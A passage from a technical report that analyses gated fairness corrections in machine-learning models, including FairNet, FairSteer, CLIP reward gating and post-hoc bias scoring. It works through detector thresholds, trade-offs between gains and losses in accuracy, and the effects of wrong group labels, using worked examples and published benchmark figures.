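| Llama 2 13B | 48.6% | 52.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 62.2% | 90.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3% | 55.5% | 65.4% |
| Vicuna 13B | 63.7% | 55.5% | 77.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.2% | 59.8% | 73.4% |

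(The always-on results for the two Vicuna models are identical on all three published measures, so at least one set is probably a copying error.)

Gating helped much more here than in FairNet, by 28 points for Llama 3. The choice of target may be one reason. When a BBQ question lacks the necessary information, a stereotyped answer is wrong by definition, so a flag for bias also marks a likely error, whereas a flag for blond hair includes thousands of people whom the network already classifies correctly. The always-on vector also reduced stereotyping, often slightly more than the gated one, but it probably pushed models towards answering "not enough information" even when the text contained the answer.

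### Overlap between FairSteer's training and test questions

The BBQ results may overstate how well the detector would work on new questions. Li and colleagues built the detector's dataset from 58,492 BBQ examples, which by their count is all of BBQ, and 10,266 examples from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They used four-fifths of this dataset for training. They then evaluated the whole system on BBQ and do not describe holding any questions back, so most of the test questions were probably in the detector's training data. They also used BBQ questions to choose the layer and calculate the steering vector.

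BBQ's questions follow templates, so a linear probe can learn a template's wording even though it cannot memorise tens of thousands of questions one by one. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) describes a stricter test of steering on BBQ that keeps all questions from the same template on one side of the split between fitting and evaluation. It also compares each steering vector with random vectors of the same length, which shows how much of an effect comes simply from disturbing the activations.

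Li and colleagues' results suggest that the detector transfers imperfectly between categories of bias. Probes trained on one category, such as age or religion, had accuracy above 90% on that category but below 80% on others. A probe trained on every category had accuracy above 90% on all of them, but that does not show how it would perform on a kind of bias absent from its training data.

Results on other benchmarks are mixed. On UNQOVER, a separate set of deliberately underspecified questions, gated steering raised accuracy for all six models. Llama 3's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 58.0%. This result is better evidence than the BBQ results, although a model could improve by declining to answer more often. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures whether a model finds stereotyped sentences more probable than matched alternatives, scores started at about 68 to 71 and fell by only 0.4 to 1.5 points.

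Accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell very little, with the largest drop on MMLU being 0.4 points, for Llama 2 7B. The MMLU evaluation may also overlap with the detector's data, since the 10,266 training examples equal 73% of the 14,042 evaluation questions. That is roughly the share that would remain after dropping every question whose answer was option D, which the researchers removed from their training prompts. But accuracy also changed by at most 0.2 points on ARC and OpenBookQA, two science tests that weren't used to train the detector. The gate therefore seems to do little harm on questions unrelated to social groups. Harm is more likely on questions that mention a social group and have a clear answer, and Li and colleagues do not report how often the detector wrongly flags those.

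### Gating a search query

A gate can also detect whether a request needs correcting, without classifying the person who made it. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gate for CLIP, a model that scores how well images and text match. A search for "a photo of a doctor" needs rebalancing if it returns mostly men, but a search for a type of car does not.

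Their gate needs no trained detector. It finds the best match for the query, then compares two similarities:

gate value = similarity(query, best match) − average similarity(attribute examples, best match)

The attribute examples are descriptions or pictures of demographic groups. A gate value below 0.02 means the best match resembles these examples almost as much as it resembles the query. In that case, the system adds a reward for balanced results, adjusts CLIP for that one query, and restores the original weights before the next query.

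In one test, the always-on balancing reward reduced the overrepresentation of the most common group in search results from 0.604 to 0.149 on a measure called MaxSkew, where zero is balanced. It also cut accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, to 53.98%, compared with 70.41% when the system adjusted CLIP without that reward. With the gate, MaxSkew was 0.151 and accuracy was 70.36%, so the gate kept almost all of the improvement in balance with almost no loss of accuracy.

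In tests by Han and colleagues, the gate switched on for 99.9% and 99.8% of queries from two collections of pictures of people, and for 0.1% of ImageNet queries. The best match for the few queries about people that it missed tended to show mostly objects or scenery. The researchers treated every query from the first two collections as needing correction and every ImageNet query as not needing it, so a gate that merely recognised pictures of people would score just as well. The harder cases are searches that ask for a particular group, such as elderly men, where balancing the results would be a mistake.

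The method is also slow. An ordinary CLIP query took 4.5 milliseconds, a query with the gate off took 111, and one with the gate on took 467. The system adjusts CLIP for every query and varies only the amount of adjustment, so even unflagged queries take about 25 times as long as ordinary ones.

A gate can only prevent the accuracy loss that comes from correcting every input. That loss was 16 points for CLIP, but some corrections cause almost none. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, removed spurious features, such as water backgrounds, from the activations for every input. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8% and overall accuracy rose from 82.1% to 86.4%. On a version of CelebA where the task was to recognise blond hair, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8% and overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

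### Separate settings for each group, and graded gates

The idea of adapting a network to the group an input belongs to predates FairNet. *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier* (Gong, Liu and Jain, 2020) describes a face recognition network with a separate set of adjustments for each demographic group, which lets it use different regions of the face for different groups. An automatic procedure selects the layers to adjust. Because every group has its own settings, there is no uncorrected network to fall back on. If a detector chose the settings, any mistake would give a person the settings meant for another group.

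Other systems vary the strength of the correction. Cui, Wang and Ning (2026), in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, wanted a language model to recommend films without using the viewer's gender, age or occupation. For each attribute they calculated a matrix, P, that removes from the activations the directions a probe uses to predict it. A gate then decides how much of each removal to apply:

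new activations = h + α₁(P₁h − h) + α₂(P₂h − h) + α₃(P₃h − h)

Here h is the original activation vector. The weights α are positive and add up to 1, so this gate can never switch off completely, and reducing the correction for gender means increasing it for age or occupation. Removing information also harms the recommendations, so another gate adds small LoRA corrections to compensate. Its weights come from sigmoid functions, so each can be anywhere between 0 and 1 regardless of the others. A sigmoid gate is better suited to a correction that most inputs do not need, because all its weights can be near zero at once.

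On MovieLens, a set of film ratings, the uncorrected system put the film a person watched next at the top of 100 candidates 58.0% of the time. Protecting all three attributes lowered this to 56.1%. The average distance between a probe's AUC and the 0.5 expected from guessing fell from 17.8 points to 0.17. These results support the system as a whole, but Cui and colleagues did not compare its graded gates with hard switches. They also trained the gates only to improve recommendations, so the gate weights do not estimate anyone's group membership.

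*Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem) proposes another kind of adaptive correction, which detects problematic neuron activations in the context of a conversation and reversibly suppresses them.

### What to do with an uncertain score

FairNet and FairSteer both use a hard switch. With a threshold of 0.5, someone with a score of 0.49 gets no correction and someone with a score of 0.51 gets all of it. Two photographs of the same person could fall on either side, and the network might label them differently as a result. A graded gate would use the score itself as the strength:

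weights used = W + score × BA

The two photographs would then get almost the same treatment. This does not make the correction more accurate, though, because a partial correction may be too weak to change a wrong answer.

In a hypothetical example, a network labels a person male if its output is above zero, and two people each have a detector score of 0.6. One is a blond man whose uncorrected output is −1, and the full correction would add 1.6. The other is a dark-haired woman whose uncorrected output is −0.5, and the full correction would add 0.7.

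| | Uncorrected | Hard switch | Graded gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond man | −1.00 (wrong) | +0.60 (right) | −0.04 (wrong) |
| Dark-haired woman | −0.50 (right) | +0.20 (wrong) | −0.08 (right) |

The hard switch helps him and harms her, while the graded gate does neither. (The example assumes that 60% of the weight change has 60% of the effect, which is only roughly true in a real network.)

The gates also differ when scores are low. Suppose 1,000 people each have a score of 0.1 and the scores are accurate, so about 100 of them belong to the minority. A hard switch at 0.5 corrects nobody, so it misses all of the roughly 100 minority members. A graded gate gives all 1,000 people a tenth of the correction, including about 900 who should get none. That may be harmless, or it may make the results wrong in a few borderline cases.

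A graded gate also depends more on calibration. If balanced training data has raised a score from 0.01 to 0.5, a hard switch can compensate with a higher threshold, but a graded gate would apply half the correction unless someone recalibrated the scores first. In FairNet's design, a graded gate would also require more computation, because nearly every photograph would need the 0.74 GFLOPs that only flagged ones need now.

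One compromise is to apply no correction below a score of 0.3, the full correction above 0.7, and a gradually increasing share in between. Another is to keep the hard switch but weaken the correction it controls. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes how to choose the strength of a steering vector by trying a range of values and measuring the sensitive attribute's influence and the task accuracy at each one.

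None of these studies compares a hard switch with a graded gate using the same detector and the same correction. The comparison would need only a second run of the test set and no new training, so a team could do it before choosing between them. The results should report minority and majority inputs with middling detector scores separately, because the two methods differ most on those inputs.

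## Choosing the threshold from gains and losses

Whichever kind of gate a system uses, someone has to decide how high a detector's score must be before the correction applies. The answer depends on how much the correction helps the minority and how much it harms everyone else. (The calculations in this section are this report's unless a source is named.)

### When a gated correction pays for itself

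Let g be the accuracy that the minority gains from the correction, and l the accuracy that the majority loses from it, both in percentage points. Flagged minority inputs make up p × TPR of all inputs, and flagged majority inputs make up (1 − p) × FPR. Unflagged inputs keep their original answers, so

change in overall accuracy = p × TPR × g − (1 − p) × FPR × l

In a population of 10,000 people with 1,500 in the minority, FairNet's detector would flag 1,412 of the minority and 293 of the majority. If g is 10 points and l is 2 points, the correction fixes about 141 errors and causes about 6, so overall accuracy rises by 1.35 points. The formula assumes that flagged people respond to the correction like the rest of their group, which may not be true of people flagged by mistake.

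Overall accuracy does not fall as long as the first term is at least as large as the second. Zhou and colleagues rearrange this into a condition on the detector:

TPR ÷ FPR ≥ [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [l ÷ g]

The required ratio grows quickly as the group shrinks:

| Base rate | l is a tenth of g | l is half of g | l equals g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.6 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 9.5 | 19 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 50 | 99 |
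| 0.1% | 100 | 500 | 999 |

A value below 1 means that no detector is necessary for overall accuracy, because a correction that is always on has a ratio of exactly 1. FairNet's detector has a ratio of 27, so it meets the condition everywhere in the first two rows. For a group that makes up 1% of inputs, it meets the condition only if l is less than about 28% of g.

The same condition can also be written in terms of precision. Among flagged inputs, a share equal to the precision gains g and the rest lose l, so the correction breaks even when

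precision = l ÷ (l + g)

If the correction gains as much for the minority as it loses for the majority, at least half the flags have to be right. If it gains nine times as much, one in ten is enough.

A test of a similar formula comes from chemistry. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, built a system that checks a language model's claims, such as molecular formulas, against databases. When a claim fails the check, the system gives the model the correct value and asks again. Wrong claims correspond to the minority, and correct claims to the majority. The model got 22% of formulas wrong, the checker caught 82% of those errors, and the model fixed 97% of the errors caught. If the system breaks no correct claims, the predicted final error rate is 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or 4.5%. The observed rate was 4%.

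In the same study, the checker caught only 19% of the errors in formation energies, which measure a compound's stability. Adding a second detector, which flagged claims when the model's repeated answers disagreed, raised this to about 94%. But for one model the second detector was not selective, because it also flagged 94% of the correct claims (a ratio of about 1), and it could not supply a reference value. The final error rate stayed the same or got worse.

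### Is the loss to the majority small?

Zhou and colleagues argue that FairNet will usually meet their condition. They expect g to be large because training moves the minority's activations towards those of majority inputs with the same task label. They expect l to be small, or even negative, because the majority's activations are already where the correction would move them. They suggest the correction might also make the majority's activations more robust.

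Their results show that l is positive. Applying the correction to everyone lowered overall accuracy by 1.7 points on CelebA and 1.6 points on MultiNLI. The majority makes up 85% of inputs on CelebA and 93% on MultiNLI, so if the minority's accuracy did not fall, the majority's accuracy must have fallen by at least 2.0 points (1.7 ÷ 0.85) on CelebA and 1.7 points (1.6 ÷ 0.93) on MultiNLI.

This is not surprising, because the triplet loss trains the added weights to move minority activations but includes no penalty for their effect on majority inputs. Adding such a penalty might reduce l directly.

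The argument also has a gap. Zhou and colleagues treat (1 − p) ÷ p as a constant for each dataset and conclude that the detector only has to exceed some small positive value. But the constant is 5.7 for a group that makes up 15% of inputs and 99 for one that makes up 1%, so a loss that is small compared with g can still require a very good detector.

### The best threshold for a calibrated score

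The condition above says whether a detector is good enough to avoid lowering accuracy. It does not say which threshold is best. Suppose that the detector gives one input a score of s, and that the score is calibrated, so that s is the probability that the input belongs to the minority. Correcting it has an expected effect of

s × g − (1 − s) × l

This is positive when

s > l ÷ (l + g)

If g is 9 points and l is 1 point, the best threshold is 0.1. The system should then correct anyone who scores above 0.1, including people who are probably not in the minority, because an unnecessary correction loses only 1 point and a needed one gains 9. If l is 9 and g is 1, the threshold is 0.9. The base rate does not appear in the rule because a calibrated score already reflects it.

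This is a standard result in decision theory. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general version and illustrates it with a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though it is probably legitimate. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) writes Elkan's threshold as the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. Pauker and Kassirer introduced an equivalent rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In the version given in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), a doctor should treat if the probability of disease exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + B ÷ H), where B is the benefit to a patient who has the disease and H is the harm to one who does not. Replacing B with g and H with l gives l ÷ (l + g).

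Elkan also warns against measuring gains and losses from different starting points. Here the starting point is the uncorrected network, so correcting a minority input gains g and leaving it alone gains nothing. Also counting each missed minority input as a loss of g would double-count the benefit and set the threshold too low, at l ÷ (l + 2g).

Another option is to keep the threshold at 0.5 and change the training data. Elkan's formula implies multiplying the number of majority examples by l ÷ g. But Elkan found that rebalancing has little effect on some common learning methods, and recommends training on the original data and then calculating the best decision from the probabilities.

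### Checking the scores first

The rule fails if the scores are not probabilities. *To do or not to do* (2021) makes this point about scores that only rank inputs. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) adds that a fixed cost-based threshold does not guarantee any error rate when a model is overconfident.

Zhou and colleagues did not report whether their detector is calibrated, but they did publish its error rates at several thresholds on CelebA:

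| Threshold | Accuracy | WGA | EOD | TPR | FPR | TPR ÷ FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 (always on) | 94.1% | 87.1% | 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 95.4% | 86.9% | 5.1 | 98.8% | 18.7% | 5.3 |
| 0.4 | 95.6% | 86.5% | 5.4 | 96.7% | 6.34% | 15.3 |
| 0.5 | 95.9% | 86.2% | 5.8 | 94.1% | 3.45% | 27.2 |
| 0.6 | 95.9% | 85.7% | 6.1 | 72.3% | 2.60% | 27.8 |
| 0.8 | 96.0% | 82.1% | 7.4 | 62.9% | 1.48% | 42.5 |
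| 1.0 (always off) | 95.8% | 77.9% | 10.6 | 0% | 0% | |

(Some of these figures differ slightly from those in the main experiments.)

Subtracting each row from the one above it gives the share of each group whose scores fall between two thresholds. At a base rate of 15%, that is enough to work out how many of the people in each band are blond:

| Detector score | Share who are blond |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0.3% |
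| 0.2 to 0.4 | 3% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 14% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 82% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 60% |
| Above 0.8 | 88% |

Only 14% of the people in the third band are blond. If the scores were calibrated, the share would be between 40% and 50%, so the detector's middle scores are not probabilities. Oddly, the share is also higher between 0.5 and 0.6 than between 0.6 and 0.8. Someone who calculated a best threshold of 0.3 and used it on these raw scores would apply the correction to many people who are very unlikely to be blond. Based on this table, the right threshold would be 0.5.

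*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that scores only have to be calibrated at the threshold, since every other input only has to fall on the correct side of it. A simpler option is to skip the formula, try every threshold on a labelled validation set, and keep the one with the best total result. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* describes this method, which Elkan also recommends for models that rank inputs well but give poor probabilities. The validation set needs enough minority examples to measure the result reliably.

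### Why the highest ratio is a different target

Zhou and colleagues recommend another way to choose the threshold, which is to set it near the point where the ratio of TPR to FPR peaks. They plotted both rates for two detectors on HateXplain, one for posts about African Americans and one for posts about women. Both rates fell as the threshold rose, and their ratio peaked at a threshold of about 0.7 to 0.8 for both groups.

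But the ratio measures how pure the flagged group is, not how many people the correction reaches. A detector that flags 1% of the minority and 0.01% of the majority has a ratio of 100 but delivers only 1% of the possible benefit. In the earlier model with two bell curves, the ratio rises without limit as the threshold increases, so maximising it would mean flagging almost nobody.

The CelebA table shows the same problem. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the ratio from 27 to 42 but lowers worst-group accuracy from 86.2% to 82.1%. Out of 10,000 people, about 468 blond people and 167 others would lose their flags and no longer get the correction. Since 74% of the removed flags were correct, removing them raises overall accuracy only if l ÷ (l + g) is above 74%.

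Zhou and colleagues' condition concerns the average over all flags, so a detector can meet it even if the flags with the lowest scores do more harm than good. At the best threshold, correcting an input whose score is exactly at the cut-off makes no difference on average. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* derives this by setting the derivative of the expected value to zero. At that threshold, the average flag usually does more good than harm, and the TPR ÷ FPR ratio may be far from its maximum.

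### Does the formula match FairNet's results?

We can also check the formula against the CelebA table, because its always-on row gives g and l. The result depends on which group's accuracy is in the WGA column. Zhou and colleagues define WGA over two groups, blond and not blond, but the number of errors discussed earlier suggests that the column may cover only blond men.

**If WGA is the accuracy on all blond people,** then g is 87.1 − 77.9, or 9.2 points. Overall accuracy fell by 1.7 points when everyone got the correction, so

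0.15 × 9.2 − 0.85 × l = −1.7

and l is about 3.6 points. The required ratio is then 5.67 × 3.6 ÷ 9.2, or about 2.2, which the detector exceeds twelve times over. At a threshold of 0.5, the formula predicts that overall accuracy should rise by 0.15 × 0.941 × 9.2 − 0.85 × 0.0345 × 3.6, or about 1.2 points. The reported rise is 0.1 points.

If WGA is the accuracy on blond men, the 9.2-point gain applies to 0.9% of the photographs and adds only 0.08 points to overall accuracy. If accuracy on blond women does not change, g averaged over all blond people is about 0.6 points, l is about 2.1 points, and the required ratio is about 21. The predicted rise at a threshold of 0.5 is 0.02 points.

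The table compares both predictions with the reported accuracy. (The always-on and always-off results are inputs to the calculation, so they are left out.)

| Threshold | Reported | Predicted, all blond people | Predicted, blond men only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95.4% | 96.6% | 95.5% |
| 0.4 | 95.6% | 96.9% | 95.8% |
| 0.5 | 95.9% | 97.0% | 95.8% |
| 0.6 | 95.9% | 96.7% | 95.8% |
| 0.8 | 96.0% | 96.6% | 95.8% |

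The blond-men predictions are all within 0.2 points of the reported figures, while the others are 0.6 to 1.3 points too high. The reported accuracy is lower than the uncorrected network's at a ratio of 15.3 and higher at 27.2, which fits a break-even point of 21 much better than one of 2.2.

The all-blond reading could still be correct despite this comparison if false positives were unusually harmful. For overall accuracy to rise by only 0.1 points at a threshold of 0.5, accuracy would have to fall by about 39 points on average for people flagged by mistake, compared with 3.6 points for the majority as a whole. That is possible in principle, since the people whom the detector mistakes for blond are not typical of the majority.

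FairNet-Full is a better test because it uses the recorded hair colour and has no false positives. It raised WGA by 10.3 points. Its overall accuracy was 95.9%, which is the figure expected if that gain applied only to blond men. If the gain had applied to all blond people, overall accuracy should have risen by about 1.5 points, to 97.3%. When Zhou and colleagues trained FairNet-Full with ordinary loss instead of the triplet loss, its WGA was 6.5 points lower, but overall accuracy was again 95.9%.

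MultiNLI shows the same pattern. FairNet-Full raised WGA on it by 11.2 points. If all inputs with negation words had gained that much, overall accuracy should have risen by 0.8 points, but it did not change.

WGA therefore seems very likely to refer to a smaller group than the paper's definition implies. Alternatively, the researchers may also have retrained the main network, which their method allows, and this may have lowered accuracy on the majority. Reporting accuracy separately for blond men, blond women, dark-haired men and dark-haired women, with the correction off, gated and always on, would settle the question. Zhou and colleagues say their code is public, so another team could retrain the system and measure these accuracies.

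The value of g matters for anyone who wants to use the method on a rarer group. With the same error rates and the same effects on each group, the detector would break even at a base rate of about 1.4% if g is 9.2 points, but at about 12% if g is 0.6 points. In the second case, CelebA's base rate of 15% is just above break-even. The paper's claim to improve fairness without reducing accuracy would then hold on this dataset because gains and losses nearly cancel, and there would be little reason to expect the same result with a rarer minority.

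### Giving the minority's gain more weight

Overall accuracy counts every error equally. Someone who thinks that an error on a badly served group matters more can count the minority's gain w times, and the threshold becomes

l ÷ (l + w × g)

With g at 0.6 points and l at 2.1, the threshold is about 0.8 when everyone counts equally and about 0.4 when w is 5. Djulbegovic and colleagues make a similar adjustment in medicine, where a patient may care more about avoiding either a stroke or the side effects of a drug. They multiply the harm of treatment by the weight the patient gives it, which raises or lowers the probability at which treatment is worthwhile.

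Few people could choose a value of w in the abstract, so it may be easier to look at what each change of threshold does. These counts are for CelebA's 19,962 test photographs and assume that WGA refers to blond men:

- **From 0.8 to 0.5:** about 7 more blond men get the right label, and about 27 more other people get the wrong one.
- **From 0.5 to 0.2:** about 1 more blond man gets the right label, and about 100 more other people get the wrong one.

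Someone might reasonably accept four extra errors for each blond man helped, particularly if the network has been failing that group for years, but hardly anyone would accept a hundred. The figure of four is very uncertain because it depends on a 0.1-point difference between rounded accuracies. If WGA refers to all blond people, there are far fewer extra errors for each person helped, about 1.2 in the first step and about 6 in the second.

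The harm of an error can also differ between groups or between kinds of error, and accuracy does not capture this. If the college in Ontario wrongly predicts that a struggling student will succeed, the student misses a call from an adviser, while a wrong prediction of failure takes up some of an adviser's time. Here, g and l should measure those consequences instead of percentage points of accuracy.

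### Choosing which individual predictions to change

So far, g and l have been averages for a whole group. But a correction doesn't help a blond woman whom the network already labels correctly, and it is unlikely to hurt someone whom the network classifies with near certainty. *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification* (Chen, Klochkov and Liu, 2024) derives a rule that accounts for each input's own gain and loss.

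Their method starts from a finished yes-or-no classifier and reverses some of its predictions. For each input it compares two quantities. The cost of a reversal is

η = 2 × (probability that the prediction is right) − 1

If a prediction has a 55% chance of being right, the opposite one has a 45% chance, so reversing it costs 10 points of expected accuracy. The benefit is the effect on the gap between groups. When the aim is to equalise the share of positive predictions between groups A and B, this is

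f = ±[P(A given the input) ÷ share of A − P(B given the input) ÷ share of B]

with a plus sign for a positive prediction and a minus sign for a negative one. The bias score is f ÷ η, the reduction in the gap per unit of accuracy lost. If group A has the higher rate of positive predictions, the method reverses every prediction whose score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose that a bank approves loans more often for group A, which makes up 80% of applicants, than for group B, which makes up 20%:

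| Model's decision | Chance it is right | Chance applicant is in B | η | f | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 55% | 5% | 0.10 | 0.94 | 9.4 |
| Approve | 90% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.2 |
| Reject | 55% | 90% | 0.10 | 4.4 | 44 |
| Reject | 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

With a threshold of 8, the bank would reverse both uncertain decisions and keep the confident ones. The rejected applicants have higher scores than the approved ones partly because group B is small, so each additional approval raises the group's approval rate more.

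To find the threshold, Chen and colleagues sort a labelled validation set by score, try each score as the cut-off, and keep the most accurate one that brings the gap below a chosen limit. They prove that if the probabilities are exactly right, no other way of changing predictions achieves higher accuracy within the same limit. The proof resembles that of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the best statistical test for a given rate of false alarms.

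The method needs no group labels once deployed, because a second model estimates the probability that an input belongs to each group. A detector on hidden layers could provide that estimate. If the group is known for certain, the rule becomes a separate decision threshold for each group. McConvey and colleagues' version at the college estimated the group from the predicted probability of success alone, which may partly explain its poor results.

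Equalising both the true and false positive rates requires two bias scores for each input, one for the gap in each rate. The method reverses a prediction when a weighted sum of the two scores exceeds 1. In a simulated example, tightening the limit on the gaps from 15 points to 1 returned some reversed predictions to their original values, so no single number can measure how biased an individual prediction is under this definition of fairness.

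Chen and colleagues tested this version on CelebA. The gap in the table is the larger of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate, whereas the EOD is the average of the two.

| Limit on the gap | "Big Nose", by gender: accuracy | Gap | "Attractive", by age: accuracy | Gap | "Attractive", by gender: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 44.9 | 82.0% | 24.7 | 81.9% | 23.8 |
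| 10 points | 83.5% | 8.4 | 79.7% | 10.9 | 80.9% | 6.7 |
| 5 points | 83.3% | 4.3 | 78.2% | 6.6 | 80.1% | 2.2 |
| 1 point | 83.2% | 1.7 | 76.9% | 2.0 | 79.3% | 4.0 |

Nearly closing the gap lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in one task and 5.1 in another, so the loss depends on the task. The limits on the gap applied to the validation data, and the gap was sometimes larger on new photographs. In the last task, tightening the limit from 5 points to 1 widened the gap on the test data.

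The group estimates did not have to be very good. For the last task, Chen and colleagues replaced their trained group model with CLIP, which they had not trained on CelebA, and used it to score how closely each photograph matched phrases such as "a photo of Attractive Male". With a limit of 5 points, accuracy was 79.9% and the gap was 1.0. The method did less well on COMPAS, a set of 5,278 criminal records used to predict reoffending. They attribute this to having too few examples to estimate the probabilities.

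Later work develops the same idea. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows how to build the per-input adjustments into training as error penalties that vary between inputs. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) makes every group's threshold depend on one number that the user can change after training. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) estimates the best accuracy any classifier could achieve at each level of fairness, which would help a team tell whether a loss of accuracy is unavoidable or due to a poor method.

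Chen and colleagues assume that the original classifier is already as accurate as possible, so every reversed prediction lowers accuracy. FairNet instead assumes that the network makes avoidable errors on the minority, so correcting it can improve both accuracy and fairness. Correcting the network therefore makes sense when the gap comes from poor learning, and reversing predictions when it reflects real differences in the data that someone has decided not to act on.

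The two approaches could be combined. A gate could use the network's confidence as well as the detector's score, and correct an input only when

s × g(x) > (1 − s) × l(x)

where g(x) and l(x) are the expected gain and loss for inputs with that level of confidence. Estimating them requires only a validation set with group and task labels, run once with the correction on and once with it off. On CelebA, this might spare most of the 2,480 blond women in the test set a correction they do not need. It would not help blond men whom the network confidently labels "not male", because their confidence scores would look the same as the women's.

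## Testing what happens to people flagged by mistake

The break-even condition that Zhou and colleagues derive assumes that people flagged by mistake respond to the correction like the rest of the majority. But a detector does not pick people at random. It flags majority members whose activations resemble the minority's, and the correction may affect them quite differently. (The calculations in this section are this report's unless a source is named.)

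### Why false flags are not a random sample

An exact version of the formula needs no assumption about who gets flagged:

change in overall accuracy = p × TPR × (gain among flagged minority inputs) − (1 − p) × FPR × (loss among flagged majority inputs)

Zhou and colleagues replace the gain and loss among flagged inputs with g and l, the averages for the whole groups. Suppose that the correction raises the minority's accuracy by 10 points and lowers the majority's by 0.5 points on average, but by 5 points among the majority members who get flagged. With FairNet's published error rates, the results for 10,000 people would be:

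| Base rate | Errors fixed in the minority | Errors added, by the average formula | Errors actually added | Predicted total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 141 | 1.5 | 15 | 140 fewer errors | 126 fewer errors |
| 1% | 9.4 | 1.7 | 17 | 8 fewer errors | 8 more errors |

At a base rate of 15%, the mistake hardly matters. At 1%, the formula predicts an improvement but the system makes things worse, because the ratio of TPR to FPR that the detector needs rises from 5 to 50, and FairNet's detector has a ratio of 27.

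A tenfold difference like this can easily arise. Suppose 5% of the majority, such as people with light brown hair, look rather like the minority, and the detector flags 60% of these lookalikes but only 0.5% of the rest of the majority. Its false positive rate is then about 3.5%. If the correction lowers accuracy by 5.7 points for the lookalikes and 0.2 points for the others, the average loss is about 0.5 points across the whole majority but about 5 points among those flagged.

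Applying the correction to everyone does give a very loose upper limit on the damage. If the correction does not help the unflagged majority, flagged people can lose at most l ÷ FPR, which is 0.5 ÷ 0.0345, or 14.5 points.

The correction could also help people flagged by mistake. If the network tends to label blond men "not male", it may make the same error on men with light brown hair, and the correction would then fix both. CelebA's hair labels are inconsistent, so some false positives are probably people whom another annotator would have called blond. But FairNet trains its correction on activations like those of people flagged by mistake, so it may change their activations more than those of other majority members. If the network already classified a dark-haired woman correctly, the change can't help her and could give her the wrong label.

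### A rough check on CelebA

Zhou and colleagues do not report accuracy for people flagged by mistake, but their results at different thresholds allow a crude estimate. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5, for example, removes the correction from people with scores in between. Overall accuracy rose by 0.3 points, or about 60 more photographs classified correctly in the test set. About 500 majority members have scores in that range, so the correction seems to have lowered their accuracy by about 12 points.

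| Detector score | Majority members in the test set | Effect of the correction on their accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14,067 | −1.8 points |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 2,139 | −1.9 points |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 500 | −12 points |
| Above 0.5 | 597 | between −2.5 and +4.2 points |

(The first three rows ignore the few blond people with such low scores. The last row assumes that worst-group accuracy refers to blond men and that accuracy on blond women did not change.)

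According to these figures, the correction did far more harm to people just below the usual threshold than to the rest of the majority, but no measurable harm to those above it. There is no obvious reason for the harm to peak in such a narrow band. Because the figures are rounded, the loss in that band could be anywhere from 8 to 16 points, and variation between training runs could widen that range. The table is therefore not good evidence of what the effect is, but it is a reason to measure the effect directly.

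### A theorem about wrong group labels

Some fairness methods still work when many of the group labels are wrong, if the errors are of certain kinds. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) studied a method that takes a finished yes-or-no classifier and changes some of its predictions at random. For example, it might turn 30% of the rejections in one group into acceptances. The method chooses four probabilities, one for each combination of prediction and group, so that the groups have equal true and false positive rates with as few errors as possible.

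Awasthi and colleagues assume that some of the group labels are wrong in the data from which the method learns these probabilities. Once the method is in use, however, it knows everyone's true group. They define bias as the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions, measured separately for people whose true label is positive and people whose true label is negative. Their theorem has two conditions:

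1. **Independent errors.** Among people with the same true label and the same group, mistakes in the group labels are unrelated to the classifier's predictions.
2. **Limited errors.** For each true label, the two groups' rates of wrong group labels add up to no more than 100%, and each is below 100%.

If both conditions hold, the bias after the adjustment is no larger than the original classifier's bias. It is strictly smaller if the original classifier was biased and the error rates add up to less than 100%. As the group labels become more accurate, the remaining bias approaches zero.

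The second condition is easy to meet. If a detector supplies the group labels, the two rates are its FPR and its miss rate, 1 − TPR. They add up to no more than 100% whenever the TPR is at least as high as the FPR, so a detector meets the condition if it does no worse than guessing. For FairNet's detector, the sum is 9.4%. Strictly, the condition has to hold for men and women separately, but Zhou and colleagues do not report separate rates.

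Independent errors in the group labels are fairly harmless. They mix the two groups and make them look more alike, so the method corrects too little, but in the right direction. It also changes fewer predictions, so it often makes fewer prediction errors overall than it would with perfect group labels. Awasthi and colleagues prove this for the case where all four combinations of group and true label are equally common.

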